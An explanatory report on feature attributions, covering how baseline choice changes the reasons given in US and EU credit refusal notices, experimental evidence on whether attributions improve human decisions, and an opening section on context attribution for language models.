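The loan applicant with an income of 35, a debt ratio of 50 and 2 years in the job scored 310. Compared with the average applicant, the debt ratio was the main reason for the low score. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at least 450, and its approved applicants have an average income of 60, a debt ratio of 25, 6 years in the job and a score of 525. The applicant scored 215 points below that average. Income accounts for 100 of those points, the debt ratio for 75 and years in the job for 40. Income is now the main reason because the comparison group has changed, although the model and the applicant have not.

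The next table adds two more baselines, the applicants who only just passed and a profile with nearly the best possible values.

| Baseline | Income, debt ratio, years in job | Score | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40, 30, 5 | 420 | −20 | −60 | −30 | Debt ratio, years in job |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 47, 28, 5 | 454 | −48 | −66 | −30 | Debt ratio, income |
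| All approved applicants | 60, 25, 6 | 525 | −100 | −75 | −40 | Income, debt ratio |
| Near-best values | 150, 0, 30 | 1,200 | −460 | −150 | −280 | Income, years in job |

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, describe near-best values as a common baseline but suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. A near-best baseline favours features with a wide range. In the loan example, even the average applicant would get income and years in the job as the two main reasons, so most notices would look alike.

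Comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants has a different weakness. In this example the average applicant scores 420 and would also be refused, so the comparison explains only 110 of the 140 points the applicant needed to pass.

Nair and colleagues also discuss using as the baseline the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which indicates the smallest sufficient change. They caution that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and that a baseline that differs for every applicant is hard to explain to customers. A lender could also look for the nearest such point by varying only the features that the applicant can readily change.

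At the extreme, the freedom to choose a baseline lets a lender choose the reason. The applicant would have been approved with an income of 70 and everything else unchanged. If the lender used that profile as the baseline, income would account for the whole 140-point gap and the other features for none of it. A baseline that changed only the debt ratio, to about 3, would make debt the only reason, and one that changed only the time in the job, to 16 years, would make employment the only reason.

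US rules limit how a lender can choose the reasons it gives. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation on notices, describes two acceptable methods. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or it can use the average for all applicants instead. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

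These methods suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. In the loan model, income earns 4 points per thousand, so the two methods give the first two rows of the table. A comparison with all approved applicants, which is not one of the named methods, produces a different main reason from both of them in this example. A lender that used it might therefore struggle to show that its results were substantially similar.

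### Computing and grouping the attributions

When features interact, a factor no longer has points of its own. Nair and colleagues then use baseline Shapley, which applies the Shapley formula with a single approved profile as the baseline. If the model contains a term b × x₁ × x₂, the share of that term's gap that goes to x₁ is

b × (x₁ᴰ − x₁ᴬ) × (x₂ᴰ + x₂ᴬ) / 2

where D marks the declined applicant and A the approved profile. The formula multiplies the difference in x₁ by the average of the two values of x₂.

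Suppose the lender adds 0.1 × income × years in job to its score. The declined applicant earns 7 points from the new term and the average approved profile earns 36, a gap of −29. Income's share of the gap is 0.1 × (35 − 60) × 4 = −10, and years in the job accounts for 0.1 × (2 − 6) × 47.5 = −19. The full attributions become −110 for income, −75 for the debt ratio and −59 for years in the job.

The CFPB's interpretations restrict the reasons to factors the system scored. Baseline Shapley never assigns any attribution to a feature the model doesn't use, but a lender that relied on conditional Shapley values might name a factor that played no part in the decision. Nair and colleagues also advise against LIME for this purpose, because the approved profile may be too far from the declined applicant for LIME's local approximation to hold.

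Credit records contain many overlapping fields, which complicates the ranking. A record may list the balance on a person's credit cards, the credit limit, and utilisation, which is the balance divided by the limit. If the software replaced only the utilisation, it would run the model on a record that no applicant could have. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) therefore treats the three fields as one group and replaces them together. With six groups, the exact calculation takes 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model for each approved applicant in the comparison.

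The score for a group of features is not generally the sum of their individual scores. Suppose a model multiplies three features, each of which is 1 in the case being explained and 0 in the baseline. Each feature gets ⅓, so the first two add up to ⅔. If those two are grouped, the group and the third feature each get ½. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a lender cannot generally get group scores by adding up TreeSHAP's output. The lender has to decide on the groups before it computes the scores.

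### How often the baseline matters

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of baseline affects the main reason. They simulated credit records in which they knew each applicant's true risk, trained a tree model on them, and had it decline the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained the decisions for 400 declined applicants by comparing each with 50 approved applicants whose predicted risk was just below the cut-off. They picked the 50 either at random or by choosing those whose records the model's trees treated most like the declined applicant's.

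Changing the comparison group from random applicants to similar ones changed the main reason for 32% of the people declined. The model's accuracy mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, while keeping the random comparison group, changed the main reason for 7%. Training the model with different software changed it for 3% to 6%.

The table describes one of the declined applicants. The attributions are in log odds of default, so a positive number counts against the applicant.

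| | Declined applicant | Random approved applicants | Similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts at least 90 days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attribution of late payments | – | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution of revolving credit (balance, limit and utilisation) | – | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution of the credit file's age | – | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | – | 1.76 | 1.75 |

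A notice based on the random group would list late payments first and the age of the credit file second. Revolving credit would not appear, because the applicant used the same share of the limit as that group. In the similar group, every applicant had been late with a payment at some point, so late payments explained less of the gap and revolving credit became the main reason.

The age of the file is a strange reason to give this applicant, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers built the simulation so that, at high utilisation, a young file meant lower risk. The attribution correctly reflected that formula, but an applicant who read "age of credit file" would probably conclude that the file was too new.

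Sudjianto and Burakov also calculated how much each group of features changed the applicant's risk, given everything else in the record. This measure, conditional weight of evidence, compares the odds of default with and without that group of features and does not involve approved applicants. The revolving credit details almost tripled this applicant's odds of default, and the late payments raised them more than sevenfold. The notice based on random applicants would therefore omit something that made the applicant considerably riskier. The researchers do not propose taking reasons from this measure, because a notice has to explain the model's score.

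All of these results come from simulated data, and they chose this case because the shift was unusually large. They regard the choice of comparison group as a policy decision that cannot be settled mathematically. The random group is closer to the CFPB's first method, which averages over everyone at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender that used similar applicants as the comparison group would get a different main reason in about a third of cases, so it is doubtful that the results are "substantially similar".

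### From a ranked list to a notice

The lender discards the features that helped the applicant and keeps those that hurt the most. Under the CFPB's interpretations, the lender may state any number of principal reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender then matches each remaining feature to a phrase, often from a standard list. The list from FICO (2025), a company that produces widely used US credit scores, includes "Accounts last reported in delinquent status" and "Amount of credit available on revolving accounts".

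The match can be wrong even when the attribution is correct. A high score for the revolving credit group may reflect a large balance, a low limit or high utilisation, and the score does not show which. The phrase about the amount of credit available would suit someone with a low limit but mislead the simulated applicant above, whose limit of about $30,800 was close to the average for similar approved applicants and whose balance was twice their average. Someone has to examine the fields within the group to choose the right phrase.

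The notice also leaves out most of what the attributions contain. According to the CFPB, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The notice for the loan applicant could read "debt ratio" and "income", without mentioning that the debt ratio was too high, how many points the applicant lost for it, or whom the lender used for comparison.

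### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Congress wanted applicants to get a more useful explanation than that they had failed to meet a lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes examples of such reasons from the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, including a short residence in the area and a recent change of job. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

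The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They must also be the actual principal reasons. Under the CFPB's interpretations, a lender must disclose a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant might not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The same would apply to the age of the 24-year-old credit file if it was among the principal reasons.

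Attributions are relevant only if the model's score led to the refusal. When a lender automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, for example, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. When an employee refuses a loan to an applicant who passed the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the employee's review. If the lender also used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons, because its decision may have rested on something else.

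The CFPB wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It added in an endnote that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

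Part of this validation is easy for baseline Shapley with a few groups. The calculation runs the lender's actual model on every combination, so it involves no approximation, and anyone can check that the scores add up to the gap. But the scores can add up even when the baseline is unsuitable. In the loan example, all four baselines would pass this check, although they produce four different lists of reasons. A useful validation would therefore also examine the comparison group, the grouping of features, and whether the phrases match the scores.

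The CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The circular had interpreted existing law, so its withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. The withdrawal removed an explicit statement that lenders must validate explanation methods, but lenders must still give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, which is difficult without some form of validation.

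In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes. The bureau removed the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, which arises when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes run for profit. None of the three concerns the notice of reasons. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticises the rule for weakening protection against discrimination. An applicant can still learn that a neutral factor led to a refusal, but the regulation now gives less support for a complaint that the factor disadvantages a protected group.

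### What the EU's data protection law requires

In the leading EU case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it disclosed a score that suggested very good credit.

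A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need, including her data, the formula, and the value each factor contributed in her case. Those values are close to a feature attribution. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the law requires.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the organisation used the data. The organisation must provide an explanation even if its system is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

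An organisation that claims trade secrecy must still give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but they left that decision to the Vienna court. Such an explanation is called counterfactual, meaning that it identifies which change in the inputs would have changed the decision.

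### Reasons and changes that would reverse a decision

For the loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation could be "You would have been approved with an income of 70,000". The attributions against all approved applicants do not provide this information. They show income as the main reason, at −100 points, but raising the applicant's income to the approved average of 60,000 would bring the score only to 410, below the pass mark of 450. Someone who knew the loan formula could work out the necessary change, but a notice does not include the formula. In a model with interactions between features, even a full set of attributions may not show what a change would do.

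*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measured this gap on a dataset of home equity credit applications. It calls a feature responsive if the applicant could reverse the decision by changing that feature alone. For a logistic regression model, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations included no responsive features. Restricting SHAP to changes that people could actually make lowered its figure only to 70.3%.

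The researchers propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, meaning the share of a feature's possible changes that would lead to approval. If the loan applicant could reduce the debt ratio to any whole number from 0 to 49, but only the four values from 0 to 3 would lead to approval, the debt ratio's responsiveness would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. Explanations built from these scores contained only responsive features, but the method guarantees that.

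The researchers present this as a way to comply with notice rules, but it may conflict with Regulation B. A past bankruptcy or late payment may be the principal reason for a refusal, yet neither would be responsive, because the applicant can't undo it. A US lender that listed only responsive features could therefore omit a reason that it has to disclose. The lender could add responsive features as advice, separately from the reasons.

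A lender that gives counterfactual explanations also has to choose which ones to give. The loan applicant could reach 450 points with an income of 70, or with an income of 45, a debt ratio of 30 and 6 years in the job. If the lender mentioned only the first option, the applicant would not learn that the debt ratio and employment had counted. To explain which data went into a decision and how, as the Court described, a lender would be safer listing the data it used and their attributions, then adding one or two realistic changes that would have led to approval. This is more than Regulation B requires, and the attributions alone don't show which changes would have been enough.

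### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rely on a system the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. The GDPR's rules cover only fully automated decisions, but Article 86 also applies when a person makes the decision with the system's help, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

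Attributions could help a lender describe the main elements of a decision. They contain no information about the system's role, such as whether an employee could overrule the score, so the lender would have to explain that separately.

It is less clear when credit applicants can use the right. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The official text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, it postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

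Applicants will probably have to wait to use the new right in Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. For high-risk systems already in service before the high-risk rules take effect, the amended Article 111 applies the Act to operators only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this would exempt a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept an existing credit model without significant design changes, even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of changes. Until the new right takes effect, an applicant in the EU can still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

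## Do people make better decisions when they are shown attributions?

Organisations show attributions to people who use a model's predictions to make decisions, such as a loan officer or doctor who can accept or overrule the model. Ideally, the attributions help them follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In experiments, attributions have improved decisions only slightly on average, compared with showing the prediction alone.

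### Understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy

Studies of explanations measure four main outcomes. Researchers usually measure understanding by asking participants to predict the model's output for a new case, a task called forward simulation. They measure trust, which is an attitude, with ratings. Reliance is how often people follow the model's advice, and accuracy is how often their final decisions are right.

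Greater trust or reliance is an improvement only if the increase depends on whether the model is right. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 borrowers will repay and is right about 80 of them. The table shows how a loan officer might respond to three displays.

| What the officer sees | Follows right predictions | Follows wrong predictions | Reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
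| Prediction alone | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 80 |
| An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 90% | 80 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |

The convincing explanation raises reliance by ten percentage points, but the officer makes as many mistakes as before. The explanation that exposes errors leaves reliance unchanged and prevents 12 mistakes. The officer avoids half of them by following more of the right predictions, and half by reducing overreliance (following the model when it is wrong). An officer who followed every prediction would also make 80 correct decisions, so the officer improves on the model only in the last row.

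Some studies compare people who see both predictions and explanations with people who get no help. Any improvement in these studies may come from the predictions. Measuring what the explanations add requires a comparison group that sees only the predictions.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Each effect in the table is a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual performance.

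| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions and explanations, against predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – examples of similar cases only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People who had both predictions and explanations did much better than people without help, but most of the gain came from the predictions. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would equal about one percentage point. People did slightly better with attributions than with other types of explanation, but the differences between types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

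The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which rises with flaws such as unclear randomisation or excluding participants after the experiment. In the comparison with predictions alone, the effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies but 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07 (p = 0.06).

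### Predicting what a model will do

An attribution can only help people understand a model if it describes the model correctly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by showing 200 online participants a series of wavy curves. In each curve, a short peak (class A) or a short valley (class B) was hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map marked the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's classification. There was no real model, so the researchers knew the right explanation and could shift the heat map away from it by an exact amount.

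Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Correct predictions of the AI's answer | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
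| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When 30% of the heat map was in the wrong place, participants did little better than guessing, and a larger error made almost no further difference. The study was too small to show whether an error of 15% does any harm. It is also unclear where real attribution methods fall on this scale, because their measured correctness depends on the metric.

Even a perfect heat map helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw one, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many of the others stayed close to 50%. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Across the whole experiment, 23 people described the heat map but not the curve underneath when asked what the AI had used.

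Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When shown a perfect heat map, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When shown a heat map that was 55% correct, 37% agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a weak substitute for testing what they learned from it.

Baer and colleagues' heat map highlighted part of the curve but did not show whether that part counted towards class A or class B. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) examined how much this direction matters. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting a model's classifications from five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. One display showed importance scores without a direction, and another showed attributions as bars that pointed towards one class or the other.

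Every student who saw the directed bars roughly added them up and picked the class with the larger total. Students who saw the undirected scores used several approaches. Some looked at the most important features and recalled earlier cases with similar values. Others remembered which way each feature had pushed the prediction before, and added up the scores accordingly. A few ignored the feature values and looked for a pattern in the scores alone, such as one class occurring whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol. That approach is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value.

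Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online and compared each person's answers with computer simulations to infer which approach they used. Among those who saw undirected scores, adding up was the most common approach (37–39%, depending on the dataset) and the most accurate. Another 22–35% seemed to ignore the scores. People who saw directed attributions predicted the model's output significantly better than people who saw no explanation, and slightly better than those who saw undirected scores.

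This success is weak evidence that participants understood the model. SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so anyone can work out the model's answer by adding up the bars, without learning how the model treats any feature. A second test gives better evidence because participants had to predict the model's answers without seeing attributions. Those who had practised with either type of score still did better than those who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned something about the model. But the researchers had already excluded 165 other people who failed a comprehension check, so the results describe only people who could read the display.

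The learning may not carry over to more complicated models. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had people practise on 20 houses and then predict a model's estimates of house prices from up to ten features. Those who had seen SHAP values or counterfactuals did no better than those who had seen no explanation.

### House prices and loans

Röber and colleagues also measured reliance and accuracy. They divided 236 online participants into four groups and showed them all a model's predictions for a set of Dutch houses. One group saw no explanation, and another saw SHAP values. A third saw a counterfactual, which described a similar house that the model would value at 50,000 less. The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gave ranges for the features instead of single values.

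Participants first saw the AI's prediction for each house and estimated the true price. Those who also saw SHAP values made slightly smaller errors than the group without explanations, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In a later stage, participants chose whether to price a house themselves or let the AI do it. SHAP values did not significantly change how often they chose the AI. The interval counterfactuals reduced errors in the first stage and made people choose the AI more often in the later one.

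Röber and colleagues found that interval counterfactuals were significantly better than no explanation, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. These results do not establish their claim that interval counterfactuals are superior to the other explanations. The extra reliance on the AI was probably useful here, since people tended to make larger errors than the AI. It does not show that they could recognise the AI's mistakes, because in that stage they had to choose before seeing any prediction. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, people in every group chose the AI most of the time and the explanations made no difference.

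In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether explanations help people recognise a model's mistakes. They asked 179 people to accept or reject four loan applications, first with a model's prediction and then again after seeing an explanation. Two of the four predictions were wrong, so someone who always followed the model would get two decisions right. Before seeing an explanation, participants on average agreed with more than three predictions and got only slightly more than two decisions right.

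LIME attributions made people agree with the model on an average of 0.27 fewer decisions out of four (p = 0.025). People also made about 0.2 more correct decisions, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.096). If-then rules had no significant effect, although participants rated them the easiest to understand. Counterfactuals increased the number of correct decisions by 0.31 (p = 0.002), despite receiving the lowest satisfaction ratings.

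The result for counterfactuals is doubtful because some of the published averages contradict each other. Most of the gain came from one group of participants, whose average rose from 2.39 correct decisions to 2.84. After seeing the explanation, its members reportedly agreed with an average of 3.48 of the model's four predictions, so they overruled only 0.52. A participant could get more than two decisions right only by overruling wrong predictions, so the group's average could not have exceeded 2.52. The experiment also had no group that made a second decision without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the decision.

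Chae and colleagues also varied participants' trust by telling some that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although the predictions were the same. Those told the higher figure made fewer correct decisions before they saw any explanation. The researchers suggest that this group trusted the model too readily, but both groups agreed with the model equally often.

### Written explanations

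A bar chart of attributions takes some practice to read, but a language model can turn the scores into a paragraph. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Martens and colleagues did this with SHAP values. More than 90% of readers found the written version more convincing, and readers tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. But the text did not change how often their decisions agreed with the model's.

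Marusich and colleagues examined written explanations in an experiment with 320 people. Participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o wrote the explanations to support its own predictions, not to translate attribution scores, but the experiment still shows how fluent reasons affect people's decisions.

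The type of display significantly affected how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03) but not how often they were right (p = 0.44). People relied on the prediction significantly more when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone, but they seemed to rely on it less again when the text was extremely persuasive. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at following it more often when it was right. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more, as in the second row of the loan officer table.

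The finding about wrong predictions comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when shown the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when shown one of the two persuasive versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extremely persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, even after the text had finished appearing.

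### Doctors and nurses

Clinicians have expert knowledge that online participants lack, so they might be better at noticing when a model relies on the wrong evidence. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each assessed nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which could result from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations marked the parts of an image the model had used.

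According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% from its baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The explanations did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

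Image attributions also added little in an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and an attribution map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement, and practice may account for some of that gain because the map came last. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

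Recent studies of SHAP displays in clinical tools have mostly measured acceptance and opinions, but greater acceptance benefits patients only when the advice is right. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians saw a tool's results alone, with SHAP values, or with both SHAP values and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most readily when they had the clinical explanation, which suggests that SHAP values alone do not explain a prediction in terms clinicians find useful.

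Opinion surveys provide even less evidence about decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a written report based on SHAP values increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. Nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists rated reports on representative heartbeats and did not have to find cases where the model was wrong. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5, but the researchers warn that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

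*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* studied the everyday use of a hospital's new scheduling system, which explained its decisions with SHAP values. The hospital gave nurses an hour of training. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly viewed the explanations, and those who viewed them more tended to be more satisfied (r = 0.456). The researchers note that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to view the explanations. They did not test whether nurses interpreted the SHAP values correctly.

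### When attributions help

An attribution contains no new facts about a case, because the software computes it from the model, the inputs and a baseline. It can still help someone who has information that the model lacks. Suppose the loan applicant's recorded debt ratio of 50 includes a loan that the applicant has since repaid. A loan officer can see from the attribution of −60 that the outdated figure had a large effect on the score. If the attribution had been close to zero, the officer could have ignored the mistake. The officer could not tell from the prediction alone whether the mistake mattered.

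*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much an explanation could help. The method calculates the best performance anyone could achieve by making ideal use of people's unaided judgements, then repeats the calculation with the explanation added. If the two results are almost the same, the explanation contains little useful information that people lack, so even a perfect reader would gain little from it.

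The researchers applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people had to judge whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, and explanations barely helped. This was to be expected, because the calculation showed that the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out. Most readers can recognise an unfavourable review without highlighted words, but deception is harder to spot, so there is more room for explanations to help.

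However, an explanation doesn't always help people with a hard task. It must give them information that they lack and can use. Most people find it hard to estimate house prices, yet SHAP values did not significantly reduce their errors. SHAP values can show how much the living area added to an estimate, but someone who knows little about the local market can't tell whether that amount is reasonable.

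Another proposed condition is that readers can check the explanation against what they know. The two text experiments suggest this is not enough. It is easy to check whether a highlighted word expresses an opinion, but such highlights did little for people who could already read the text. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could also have checked the image explanations, and knew enough to recognise that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis. To benefit, they had to notice the highlighted area, treat it as a reason to doubt the prediction, and then reach the right diagnosis themselves. An attribution helps with at most the first two steps.

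The display affects how well people understand an explanation, as the directed bars in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study show, and also what they think of it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP values with scores from an ablation method, using members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the ablation scores more. When the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between ablation scores in text and SHAP values in a chart, so people seemed mainly to prefer text.

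Some users want more than one kind of explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview. Eight wanted to combine it with other explanations, and several suggested using counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful. Using counterfactuals only for doubtful predictions would save time in routine cases, but it would not help with a wrong prediction that looked convincing, because nobody would ask for the second explanation.

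There is less evidence that a better display improves decisions. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, people liked the if-then rules best, but the rules did not make them more accurate. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, and suggests that each type may suit some tasks and not others. So a designer can't choose a display from users' ratings, or assume that one that works for loans will also work for medical scans.

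### Could better experiments show a larger benefit?

Defenders of attributions can reply that many experiments test attributions under conditions where they are unlikely to help. In the opinion task, for example, the explanations contained almost nothing that people needed. Online participants also have less at stake than a doctor or loan officer, and may not study a chart carefully for a small payment. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have lacked the motivation for a demanding task.

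Most experiments are also too small to detect a slight benefit. A simple two-group experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09. Röber and colleagues had about 60 per group, so their result for SHAP values does not rule out a small improvement. Combining many studies reduces this problem. The upper end of Haag's interval is 0.16, which makes a large average benefit unlikely for tasks like those in the experiments.

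Poor study designs can exaggerate the benefit as well as hide it. The studies with a high risk of bias reported larger effects than the more careful ones. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported that explanations improved accuracy, but the participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them agree with the tool more often would therefore have made them more accurate, even an explanation that was equally persuasive when the tool was wrong. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend that later studies include incorrect advice.

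An organisation can avoid the main weaknesses of these experiments when it tests whether attributions help its own staff. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing people without explanations first, so that designers can learn what people miss and choose explanations that supply it. The organisation could then compare staff who see attributions with staff who see only the predictions, using real cases that include the model's usual share of mistakes. It should count separately how often each group follows right predictions and wrong ones, because the overall rate of reliance can rise or stay the same whether or not decisions improve.

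## How are attributions used with language models in service?

Most of the models discussed so far turn a fixed list of inputs into one number or class. A language model turns text into more text, so explaining its output requires deciding what counts as a feature and what counts as the prediction. In a typical business use, software searches a company's documents for passages related to a user's question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. The supplied text is called the context. Context attribution gives each passage, sentence or word in the context a score for how much it contributed to the answer. These scores can help a company find answers that its documents don't support, trace an unexpected answer to the text that caused it, and show users where an answer came from.

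### What changes when the output is text

A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, so ablating each one separately would take thousands of runs. Scores for single words can also be hard to interpret because meaning depends on how words combine. In "the fee does not apply to students", removing "not" reverses the rule, and removing "students" leaves an incomplete sentence. Researchers therefore often remove whole sentences or passages, which reduces the number of features and keeps related words together.

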